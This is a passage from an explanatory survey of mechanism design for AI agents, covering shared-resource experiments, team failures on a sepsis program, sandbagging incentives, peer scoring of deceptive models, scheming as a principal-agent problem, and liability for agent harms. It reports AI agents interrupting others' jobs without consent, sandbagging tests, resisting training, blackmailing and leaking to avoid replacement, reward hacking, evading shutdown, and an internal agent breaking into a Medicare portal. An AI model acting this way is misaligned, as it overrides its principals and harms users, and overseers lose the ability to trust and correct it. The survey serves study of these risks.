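| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The agents in the separate-agent columns could send each other messages. Without messages, Opus 5 agents achieved 7% of the best value from the token budget, and Sonnet 5 agents achieved 2%.

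This looks like the overuse that theory predicts for a shared resource, but greed was only part of the cause. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Other agents spent tokens on jobs they never finished. Adding an agent solely to direct the others, and telling it to rank jobs by value, raised the results of groups of four and eight above those of a single agent serving everyone.

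Opus 5 agents never stopped or shrank another user's job without consent, while the GPT-5.6 and Qwen agents did so about four to seven times per run. A purely selfish agent would have little reason to show Opus 5's restraint, so this is some of the better evidence that training can make agents cooperative. The restraint also had a drawback, since groups usually achieved more in runs where an agent interfered, though a user who lost a job that way would be unlikely to accept the group's gain as a justification.

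In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a shared food order or booking, and one user had made a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. Teammates had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without the check.

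In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. Wording therefore had a large effect here too, although these instructions told agents what to do and did not just redescribe the rules. Paliskara and colleagues never charged anyone for tokens or appointments, so their experiments don't show how much a price would have helped. Newer models have since replaced all the Claude and GPT models they used.

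### Agents that all choose alike

A price or a warning can also fail because too many agents respond to it in the same way. If two roads lead to a city and every agent hears that one may become crowded, all of them may take the other and cause a jam there. People with different habits spread out more. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 129 of the 240 people had average journeys under 60 minutes, but none of the agents did. Mixed groups had lower total costs than groups of agents alone, though when agents made up a large share of a group, their journeys were longer than the people's.

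This can happen without any agent making an obvious mistake. The equilibrium requires some agents to take one road and some the other, but copies of one model with the same information have nothing to determine which of them should take which road. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a possible remedy, which is to give each agent a different random number that it can base its choice on. Groups of nine agents chose between services that could together complete eight requests, and groups left capacity unused with all five models tested. With two of the models, groups left markedly less capacity unused when each agent saw a different random number than when all nine saw the same one, even though the agents chose each service about equally often overall.

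### Teams that share a goal

Agents can let a group down even when they gain nothing from it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked a single agent and a team of nine each to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In the team, a manager split the work among eight programmers.

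| Model | Change in the share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 point |

Newer models have since replaced all five. The most capable of the five had the largest gap on this task but the smallest, 3 points, on the task of building a news recommender that avoids misinformation. A test of a single agent, or of a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will do on another task.

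Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programming agent finished its own part, and often nobody ran the whole program on real data. When agents did notice that it missed sick patients, they were less likely to fix the problem than an agent working alone. Differences in whether anyone tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the recommender task.

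These agents had no effort or money to save and no conflicting goals, so their behavior differs from free-riding in a team whose members share the credit, though it looks similar from outside. For the same reason, it is not clear that a bonus for results would have changed anything. Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. That brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent, but Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short on the recommender.

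## Agents whose goals and abilities the designer does not know

A designer can use VCG without knowing how much a bidder values an item, but VCG assumes that the bidder cares only about items and money and can do nothing except bid. Taxes on actions assume that the principal knows which actions an agent can take. A company that deploys a new language model may not know what goals the model will pursue or everything it can do, because both emerge from training.

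Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, drop both assumptions. In their framework, an agent's type covers its goals, the actions it can take, its beliefs about the world and the information it will receive before it acts. The designer knows only how likely each type is. The mechanism then runs in four steps:

1. The agent reports a type.
2. The mechanism recommends a plan and attaches a reward to each action. A reward of minus infinity stands for a ban.
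3. The agent privately learns more about the situation.
4. The agent acts, and may ignore the plan.

A "report" here can be any behaviour the designer takes into account, such as a test score, a request for permission or a record from a trial period.

Agents can hide abilities they have, but tests can stop them from claiming abilities they lack. A model that can break into a computer can fail a hacking test on purpose, but a model without that skill can't pass. Bergemann and colleagues therefore let an agent claim to be any type whose tests it can pass. This seems reasonable as long as weak models haven't seen the test answers in advance. These tests don't prevent agents from making false claims about their goals.

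The mechanism also has to secure honesty and obedience together, because an agent may gain by combining two deviations that would each leave it worse off alone. Suppose a model that tests as strong earns 8 under close supervision, and one that tests as weak earns 5 under light supervision. A strong model loses 3 if it feigns weakness and then does its job, and it also loses if it steals under close supervision, because it gets caught. But it gains if it feigns weakness and then steals 10 under light supervision. The revelation principle still holds once the rules deter such combinations.

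### When a high score means less freedom

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that require stronger safeguards as a model's measured abilities grow. If those safeguards limit what a model may do, a model whose goals are easier to reach with fewer limits has an incentive to sandbag.

Bergemann and colleagues analyse this with a simple model, illustrated here with a purchasing agent. The right order size is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. The agent learns the right size but wants to order *b* units more, where *b* is its bias. The buyer can cap orders at *L* and wants to minimise the average squared difference between the order and the right size.

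When the limit binds, the right order lies between *L* − *b* and 100. The agent then orders at most *b* too much or 100 − *L* too little. The best limit makes these two maximum errors equal, so *L* = 100 − *b*. Suppose a weaker model can handle orders up to 80 and a stronger one can handle any order.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, if ability reduces bias | 40 | 10 |
| Best limit | 60 | 90 |
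| Bias, if ability increases bias | 10 | 40 |
| Best limit | 80 | 60 |

If ability reduces bias, the buyer can test the models and set a limit of 90 for a model that passes and 60 for one that fails. The weaker model can't pass, and the stronger model gains nothing by failing on purpose, because that would only lower its limit. The buyer does as well as if it had known each model's ability and bias from the start.

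If ability increases bias, the stronger model fails the test on purpose and gets the limit of 80 instead of 60. To prevent this, the buyer must give the stronger model at least as high a limit as the weaker one, which is the opposite of what it wants. The best it can do is to set one limit for both, so testing achieves nothing. If the two models are equally likely, that limit is

100 − √((10² + 40²)/2) ≈ 71.

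The average squared error is then 468, compared with 423 if the buyer could identify the models. It would be 490 if the buyer set limits of 80 and 60 and the stronger model sandbagged.

Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. They also cover a mixed case in which models of moderate ability are the most biased. In that case, the best rule sets the same limit for a range of models and loosens it only for models that demonstrate very high ability.

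However, the designer has to know how bias changes with ability, and nobody has established this for real models. If a buyer wrongly assumed that ability reduces bias, it would set limits of 60 and 90, and its average squared error would rise to 642, which is worse than the result of sandbagging.

Better tests would help whichever pattern holds. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which adding a little noise to a model helped uncover hidden abilities. They also cite 2026 work in which models resisted training meant to bring out an ability by avoiding the behaviour the training would have reinforced.

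If all models are equally able, each can claim any goals it likes, and tests of ability can't separate them. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a single limit then does at least as well as any menu of permissions, as long as no bias is too large. Uncertainty about goals can help the buyer. If the bias is known to be 40, the average squared error is 747, but if it is equally likely to be 30 or 50, the error is 726. A limit of about 59 restrains the more biased model, while the less biased one uses its freedom well. When average bias is low, uncertainty hurts the buyer, so research that reveals a model's goals is worth more for models that are already fairly well aligned.

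### Scoring reports against other reports

A designer with several agents can use peer scoring even when nobody can check the truth. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) developed it for product reviews and similar ratings.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85% of buyers and a bad one 45%. A dissatisfied buyer suspects that the product is bad but still thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If the website pays reviewers for agreeing with each other, she will therefore do better by claiming to be satisfied.

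Miller and colleagues instead treat her report as a forecast. The website works out what her report implies about another buyer's report and scores that forecast. One suitable formula is the quadratic rule:

score = 2*p* − Σ *q*².

Here *p* is the forecast probability of the other buyer's actual report, and the sum runs over the forecast probabilities *q* of all possible reports. A report of "dissatisfied" implies a 54% chance that the other buyer is satisfied, and a report of "satisfied" implies 71%. A dissatisfied buyer expects a score of 0.50 if she is honest and 0.44 if she lies. A satisfied buyer expects 0.59 if she is honest and 0.53 if she lies. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The website can multiply all the scores by a constant to make careful reviewing worth the effort.

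The website has to know these probabilities in advance. Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" of 2004 removes that requirement by also asking each person to predict what others will answer. As *creating truth telling* (2016) explains, the method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. In the example, the dissatisfied buyer expects 46% of the others to be dissatisfied. She expects satisfied buyers to predict only 29%, so she expects the average prediction to be about 37%. Because she expects "dissatisfied" to be more common than predicted, she has a reason to report it.

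### Two inspectors who both want to launch

Bergemann and colleagues use peer scoring to control what agents do as well as what they report. Their two-type example could describe two agents that inspect a system before its launch. The system is equally likely to be sound or faulty. If it is sound, neither agent sees a fault. If it is faulty, exactly one agent sees a fault, and it is equally likely to be either of them. The owner wants to launch only a sound system, but both agents always want a launch.

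An agent that saw no fault believes there is a 2/3 chance that the other saw none either. An agent that saw a fault is certain that the other saw none. The quadratic rule turns these beliefs into scores.

| Agent's own report | Other agent reports no fault | Other agent reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that saw no fault expects a score of 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from reporting honestly and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 from reporting a fault. An agent that saw a fault gets 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Honesty therefore raises the expected score by 2/9 in both cases.

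The owner also charges each agent what a launch is worth to it, so that neither agent gains from a launch, and bans any action that the reports don't call for. The agents then launch exactly when the system is sound. Bergemann and colleagues prove that peer scoring can support any rule the agents are able to follow, provided that different types always have different beliefs about the other agents and that rewards can be as large as necessary.

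But the proof shows only that honesty is one equilibrium. In the example, there is another in which the first agent always reports no fault and the second always reports a fault, whatever they saw. Neither gains by switching, since the first would drop from 1/9 to −1 and the second from 1 to 7/9. With these reports, the system never launches, even when it is sound.

### Scoring language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer scoring to written answers. Several models answer the same question. A separate and usually much smaller model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert read receives

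log Pr(other answer | this answer) − log Pr(other answer).

If reading an answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. The expert doesn't have to know the right answer.

For their main test, Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on a 7-billion-parameter model's direct judgments of the answers worked less well.

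In further tests, direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scoring still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone and so relies more on the answer it reads, which means the author of a misleading answer is penalized more heavily. Peer scoring could work much worse with a larger expert. With one of 7 billion parameters, peer scores were slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

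Results also varied by subject. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average peer scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. All the models they tested are now old.

### Agreeing on a useless answer

Peer scoring can give agents higher scores for coordinating on an uninformative answer than for being honest. In the product example, buyers who all report "satisfied" whatever happened each get 0.83, compared with an average of 0.56 if all are honest. If only one buyer switched to "dissatisfied", that buyer would get 0.57.

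*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people paid by peer scoring soon coordinated on an equilibrium of false reports that paid more. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that participants told the truth more often when they received a fixed payment. It also points out that the task took little effort and that nobody had told the participants honesty was an equilibrium. It proposes adjusting the payments so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other.

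Language models can learn during training to earn rewards without answering correctly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that earned a reward whenever its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. It learned to give 0 as its final answer regardless of the question. On one chemistry problem, it worked out the correct mass of 68.4 grams, then answered 0 and received the full reward.

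That reward was for simple agreement, which Miller and colleagues had warned against rewarding. But *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) finds that majority votes can replace verified answers when a model's errors are rare and differ from question to question, though it predicts that they will fail when errors are shared. A bonus for trying different answers can also help. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), every run with a bonus at 80% of the predicted threshold collapsed onto one answer, and none did when the bonus was about 20% above it.

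The scoring by Qiu and colleagues is harder to exploit. If all the models always gave the same answer and the expert expected this, reading one answer would not help it predict another, and everyone would score zero. They prove that honesty is the highest-scoring equilibrium for every agent if all the models and experts start with the same beliefs. But if the expert doesn't expect the coordination, one answer still helps it predict the next, so the models can still score. In one test with four models, the deceptive ones outscored the honest ones once they made up at least half the group. With a smaller expert, honest models usually kept their advantage.

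Shared errors can distort the scores even when agents don't coordinate. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) assumes that agents' reports are independent given the truth, because the agents run separately. Bara's revenue test contradicts this assumption for copies of one model that read the same document.

### Using one agent to correct another

A designer can also tie each agent's reward to what another agent does. Suppose two agents estimate the value of a house. Both know that it is worth 100, but the first wants its estimate to be 10 too high and the second wants its estimate to be 20 too low. The designer doesn't know the value or these biases, but knows that the second agent's bias is always twice as large as the first's and in the opposite direction.

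Bergemann and colleagues construct rewards that depend only on the gap between the two estimates. In the only equilibrium, this gap equals the difference between the biases multiplied by η, a small number that the designer chooses. With η = 0.1, the agents report 101.5 and 98.5. Dividing the gap of 3 by 0.1 shows that the biases are 30 apart, and their known ratio then gives biases of 10 and −20. The reward formula uses these values to cancel each agent's bias in one round. With η = 0.01, each estimate would be 0.15 away from the true value.

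This works only because the designer knows how the biases are related. If both agents in fact wanted estimates that were 10 too high, the same formula would lead both to report 110. With no gap between the reports, the rewards would correct nothing, and the designer would see two agents in agreement. Two copies of the same model could easily share a bias like this. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to design the rewards when the biases have no known relation.

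They also study a weaker model that monitors a stronger one. The monitor can detect the stronger agent's bias but has its own. In the purchasing example, suppose the monitor is biased toward orders that are 10 units too large. The table shows the buyer's average squared error.

| What the monitor can do | Agent wants 30 units too many | Agent is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent or replace it with a fixed order of 50 | 900 | 0 |
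| Set limits on orders | 633 | 27 |
| Set rewards for each order size | 100 | 100 |

A more powerful monitor is better at correcting a biased agent but can also impose its own bias on an unbiased one. Bergemann and colleagues prevent this by restricting which rewards the monitor can choose. With these restrictions, if the monitor misstates the agent's bias, the agent sometimes prefers an extreme action that the monitor dislikes even more than the buyer's ideal action.

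### Whether models have preferences

These mechanisms treat an agent as if it had stable preferences. Bergemann and colleagues offer three ways to understand that assumption for a language model. Its preferences could be whatever training has reinforced, just a convenient description of consistent choices, or a standard that models will approach as competition penalises inconsistency.

Models make fairly consistent choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes in four areas, such as countries and policies. A single ranking for each model and area, fitted to some of the choices, correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the rest. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied choices between real tasks and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, though it cites other work that found only moderate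 coherence.

Even when a model's choices are consistent, a mechanism may not be able to use them to motivate it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found a gap between how models rank outcomes and how they behave. A model may choose one outcome over another whenever it is asked, yet not work harder to bring about the outcome it chose.

Preferences can also change with details that shouldn't matter. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, but it treats this consistency as separate from ignoring economically irrelevant features of a question. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards. Changing the description of the situation shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and hardly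 affected others. Bergemann and colleagues accept that their results may hold only for a given prompt. If so, an agent's type could change whenever its owner edits its instructions.

An agent that bids for its owner also needs to represent the owner's preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gave six models a description of what a person wanted in a flight, flat or hotel. The values the models estimated for single options were often inconsistent with their answers about pairs of offers. A strategy-proof auction can't help an owner whose agent has no stable value to report.

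### Training rewards and unlimited penalties

In the theory, a reward is something an agent wants, and the agent's type stays the same while it pursues the reward. A reward in training changes the model itself by making certain behaviour more likely, whether or not the model wants anything. A payment in deployment goes to the model's owner and leaves the model unchanged. It affects the model's behaviour only if training or instructions have led the model to pursue it.

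Training can still produce behaviour that looks strategic. If developers retrain models they catch misbehaving, the models that remain may be those that misbehave only when nobody is watching. Bergemann and colleagues point out that this can happen without any model understanding its situation. A model trained with peer scores could similarly learn to be honest only when it detects that it is being scored.

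Bergemann and colleagues assume that a developer can set rewards of any size without giving anything up, since a reward is just a number the developer enters. But a larger number isn't always a stronger incentive. Qiu and colleagues, for example, trained on only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, so multiplying every score by a thousand would not have changed the training.

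Outside training, a large reward costs money. In the proof for peer scoring, the score has to be multiplied by at least *M*/δ, where *M* is the most an agent can gain from lying, not counting its score, and δ is the smallest amount by which a lie lowers its score before multiplication. With *M* = 1 and the inspectors' δ of 2/9, the multiplier must be at least 4.5. But if one type of agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the other agent saw a fault, and another type thinks the chance is 51%, δ is only 0.0002 and the multiplier must be at least 5,000. No multiplier is large enough for an agent that will pursue its goal no matter what it loses, like the agents whose behavior taxes can't change.

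An infinite penalty is realistic when software can block an action completely, for example by withholding a password. It is impossible when the designer can't detect the action or doesn't know the agent can take it.

### Scheming as a principal-agent problem

In AI safety, scheming means that a model secretly pursues goals its developers or users don't share. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that principal-agent theory, from economics, is the right theory for scheming. In this theory, a principal delegates work to an agent that has private information and different goals. The principal may be a person or another language model that hands out subtasks.

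Agents have private information for several reasons. Each agent sees files and messages that the principal doesn't. People can't fully interpret a model's internal calculations, and its written reasoning may be hidden or inaccurate. Checking everything would take so much work that there would be no point in delegating. As evidence of conflicting goals, Rauba and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anthropic. In its simulations, models from every developer tested sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

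Rauba and colleagues match two kinds of scheming to standard economic problems. A model that secretly works against its principal now is a case of hidden action. A model that behaves well to gain trust and power for later use is a case of adverse selection, in which an agent hides its type before the principal hires it. The remedies for hidden action are better monitoring or payment for results, and the remedy for adverse selection is tests that separate good agents from bad ones.

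The match isn't perfect, because a model can combine the two problems by hiding its goals in testing and abusing its access later. A designer who treats them separately could miss this, which is why Bergemann and colleagues require honesty and obedience together. Rauba and colleagues also concede that it is unclear what counts as a contract with a model. They suggest treating the model's release outside the laboratory as the moment of hiring.

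One of the three objections they respond to is that language models aren't rational. They reply that developers train models to optimise objectives, so the assumption of rationality may suit models better than it suits people. But a model trained to optimise an objective doesn't necessarily calculate its best response to a new payment rule. Claude Sonnet 5's mistakes in reworded second-price auctions show that even a capable model can depart far from its best response.

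Another objection is that better technology will let principals see everything their agents do. Rauba and colleagues answer that monitoring will remain costly, and that even full access to a model's internal state wouldn't reliably reveal its intentions. This seems right for now, although incomplete monitoring can still deter misconduct if penalties work.

The third objection is that nobody can design mechanisms for AI agents that work as well as those for people. They reply only that a principal can restrict what agents are able to do and reward them for doing what it wants. They leave future research to work out which contracts would make a model reveal its abilities or do demanding work faithfully. It is also unclear what such a contract could offer. A bonus means little to a model whose main goal is to avoid replacement, and a promise never to replace it would take away the principal's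 most important safeguard.

An employer mostly has to accept the preferences its workers already have, whereas a developer can retrain a model, run copies of it in thousands of tests and examine its internal workings. If a developer finds that a model is scheming, changing its goals may be a better response than offering it incentives to behave well. Incentives matter more when the developer can't tell whether the change worked, or when the agent belongs to someone else.

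## Setting and enforcing rules where AI agents trade at scale

An auction needs someone to run it, and a tax needs someone with the power to collect it. When agents from many owners meet on the open internet, it may not be clear who can do either.

In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents have in common: singular governance, federated governance and open environments.

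| Who governs | What the rule-maker can do | Mechanisms available | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Set each agent's goals and permissions, and read its records | Direct instructions, internal budgets and auctions | Errors spread between agents that trust each other |
| Several organisations accept common rules | Write terms, run shared systems and suspend members | Auctions, votes, taxes, quotas, deposits, contracts | Nobody can inspect the other members' agents |
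| Nobody governs the whole | Protect its own agents and choose whom they deal with | Voluntary credentials, reputation, escrow | Nobody can make the others join |

A company that controls every agent in its system has little need for incentives against cheating, because it can change the agents directly. But outside agents can enter the system without the company noticing. If a customer uses an AI browser to contact the company's help desk, the company's agent is dealing with an agent that somebody else controls.

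Most of the mechanisms in the earlier sections belong in the middle tier, where a marketplace or a group of firms can bind every participant. Voluntary restraint isn't enough there because, as Reid and colleagues point out, an organisation whose agents limit their use of a shared resource will lose out to those whose agents don't.

Where nobody sets or enforces rules, an owner can restrict its agent to a narrow task to limit what a hostile stranger can get out of it. An owner that wants a more capable agent has to either treat every stranger as untrustworthy or deal only with agents that have adopted the same voluntary standards.

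Trade of this last kind was still small in mid-2026. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly used agents internally or gave customer-facing agents very little freedom, and they rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Much of the infrastructure for open trade therefore existed before the trade did.

### A separate economy for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), classifies agent economies along two dimensions. One is whether somebody planned the economy or it emerged as people adopted agents. The other is permeability, which is how easily the agent economy and the human economy affect each other. A test market with play money is planned and almost impermeable. Agents that shop with their owners' bank cards are joining the existing economy, and Tomašev and colleagues expect this unplanned, permeable kind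 to develop unless people act to prevent it.

Tomašev and colleagues want some separation between the agent economy and the human one, mainly because of the risk of a crash. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which US shares briefly lost roughly $1 trillion. A special currency for agents, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money, could contain such a failure. If a platform's users could convert at most $1 million of credits a day, a bug that doubled everyone's balance would cost outsiders no more than that before staff could respond the next morning. However, the limit could also start a run, since owners who feared a freeze would rush to convert first. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed economy would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses.

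They also propose auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Suppose Ann's and Ben's agents each have 100 credits to spend on ten hours of computing and ten database searches. Ann values an hour at 3 and a search at 1, and Ben values them the other way around. If each hour and each search costs 10 credits, Ann's agent buys all the computing and Ben's buys all the searches. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test", because neither would rather have what the other got.

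Equal budgets don't make honesty the best strategy, though. Suppose the auction sets prices so that reported demand matches supply, and Ann's agent claims that a search is worth twice as much to her as an hour. The prices are then about 6.7 credits per hour and 13.3 per search. Ann still gets all ten hours, for 67 credits, and has enough left for 2.5 searches. Ben gets only 7.5 searches. With thousands of bidders, one agent's report would hardly move the prices, so this problem is worst in small markets.

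Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources, so equal budgets don't guarantee fair results. People who have no agent, or don't want one, are left out. A fair division can also have a lower total value than the best unfair one. And because every user gets a grant, people can profit by creating fake users, so some grants would require proof of personhood.

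The paper offers proposals, not experiments. It recommends trying them first in supervised pilots, such as agents that manage a university campus's electricity.

### Identities, payments and records

**Identity.** A decentralised identifier is a lasting name whose holder can prove control of it with a cryptographic key. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about that holder. For example, a marketplace can sign a statement that a seller has completed 200 sales, and any buyer's agent can check the signature. These checks deter impersonation and invented track records, but they don't stop a seller with 200 genuine sales from cheating on the next one. Some credentials also let an agent prove that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its whole budget, which a seller could use to raise the price.

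The technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but in August 2026 Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. Credentials are also hard to cancel, because without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check them. Short expiry dates help, but they work poorly for agents that run for months.

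**Payments.** Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards. It lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank recognise that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services at around the same time. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, adds a user-signed record of what the agent may buy. These systems make it harder for an agent to pass as its owner, or for an owner to deny authorising a purchase. They are available, but that doesn't mean many people use them.

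Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical case that correct identification would not prevent. A company mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 days into the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it signs a deal above the new one. The remedy is to make the agent check its limit again before committing and to allow a cooling-off period before the deal becomes final.

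In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Suppose a job costs the seller 60, is worth 150 to the buyer and has a price of 100. If the buyer pays in advance, the seller gains 100 by disappearing and only 40 by doing the work. If payment is due after delivery, the buyer gains 150 by refusing to pay and only 50 by paying. Escrow removes both temptations, as long as someone can tell whether the seller delivered.

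A program can release the money automatically when the seller transfers a digital token, but somebody has to judge disputes over whether a report is good enough. Suppose a successful complaint gets the buyer a refund of 100, and the judge wrongly accepts 20% of false complaints. A buyer who always complains then recovers an average of 20 per job. To deter this, the rules have to charge buyers at least 25 for each complaint they lose. Since false complaints fail 80% of the time, a fee of 25 averages 20 per job, which cancels the gain.

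**Public registries.** ERC-8004, an August 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, describes public registries for agents' identities, feedback from their clients and checks of their work. A public record deters an agent from quietly deleting bad reviews, but ERC-8004 acknowledges that fake clients can still inflate a score. Zhang and colleagues' scheme goes further by tying an agent's code to a responsible user, but they have tested it only as a prototype and have not yet measured what it would cost to run on a blockchain.

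Reid and colleagues add a problem specific to language models, which give too much weight to praise when they summarise what others have said about an agent. A reputation system therefore has to reward honest criticism, and Reid and colleagues know of no working system that both does this and resists fake identities.

**Marketplace terms.** A marketplace can forbid misleading offers, require members to share their records and suspend those that break the rules. The threat of suspension works on agents' owners who need access to the marketplace's customers. But the marketplace has to know when it is dealing with an agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its shopping agent had entered Amazon's store disguised as an ordinary browser. Tests meant to tell people from programs are a weak defence, because capable agents increasingly pass them.

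### Making the owner pay

The money in an AI agent's wallet belongs to the agent's owner, who can start a copy if a marketplace bans the agent. A fine therefore has to fall on a person or company that can choose a safer model, restrict the agent's permissions or watch it more closely.

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance per year of causing $1 million of harm to strangers. Its owner can cut the chance to 0.5% by spending $10,000 on safeguards. The safeguards are worth buying because they prevent an average of $15,000 of harm a year, and an owner who must pay for all the harm will buy them.

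An owner with only $400,000 will not pay for the safeguards, because it can never lose more than that. The safeguards save it 1.5% of $400,000, or $6,000. It would need about $667,000 of its own money at stake before they paid for themselves. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. It could be common among owners of AI agents, because a tiny company can run thousands of agents and a dishonest one can keep its assets elsewhere.

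Insurance can help, but only under certain conditions. The table shows the owner's average yearly cost if the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

| Owner's situation | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Better for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay for all the harm | $20,000 | $15,000 | Buy them |
| Has $400,000 and no insurance | $8,000 | $12,000 | Do without |
| Must insure, and safeguards lower the premium | $20,000 | $15,000 | Buy them |
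| Must insure, and everyone pays the same premium | $20,000 | $30,000 | Do without |

The insurance has to be compulsory because the poorer owner would not choose it. Going uninsured without safeguards costs that owner $8,000 a year, while insurance and safeguards together cost $15,000. The insurer also has to check the safeguards and reward them with a lower premium. Otherwise, insurance compensates the victims but gives the owner no reason to be careful.

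A deposit, like the ones Ethereum's validators make, would have to be about $667,000 in this example. That would stop an owner from hiding its assets, but it would also keep out honest owners that can't raise the money. A lender or guarantor could pay the deposit for them, and would then have its own reason to check the safeguards.

Agents are also harder to insure when many of them run on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 owners, each with an agent that has a 0.5% chance of causing $1 million of harm in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about five claims a year. If one flaw in the model makes all the agents fail together, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. An insurer without that much capital could not pay for all the harm.

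It may also be unclear which party should pay. Tomašev and colleagues list possible causes of harm, including a faulty model, faulty software around it, a malicious request from the user and an attack by another agent. Splitting the damages can weaken each party's incentive to prevent harm. If a developer could spend $6,000 to prevent $10,000 of expected harm, but a court would make it pay only half the damages, prevention would save it just $5,000. The developer would therefore not spend the money.

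Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of cooperating agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation, so that a victim would not have to work out which agent was at fault. But the group's owners would still have to divide the damages among themselves, which brings back the free-riding problem in teams. A corporation also has assets and a list of members, which a group of agents that worked together only briefly may lack.

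Fines cannot work against an agent that has no owner. Reid and colleagues consider agents that outlive the people responsible for them, or that copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The only remedies are preventive, such as limits on how much an agent can spend or how many copies of itself it can start.

### The Medicare breach

A breach in June 2026 shows how much such incentives could have helped. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released by the Australian government. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Then, early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public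 data.

OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach after reviewing past runs |
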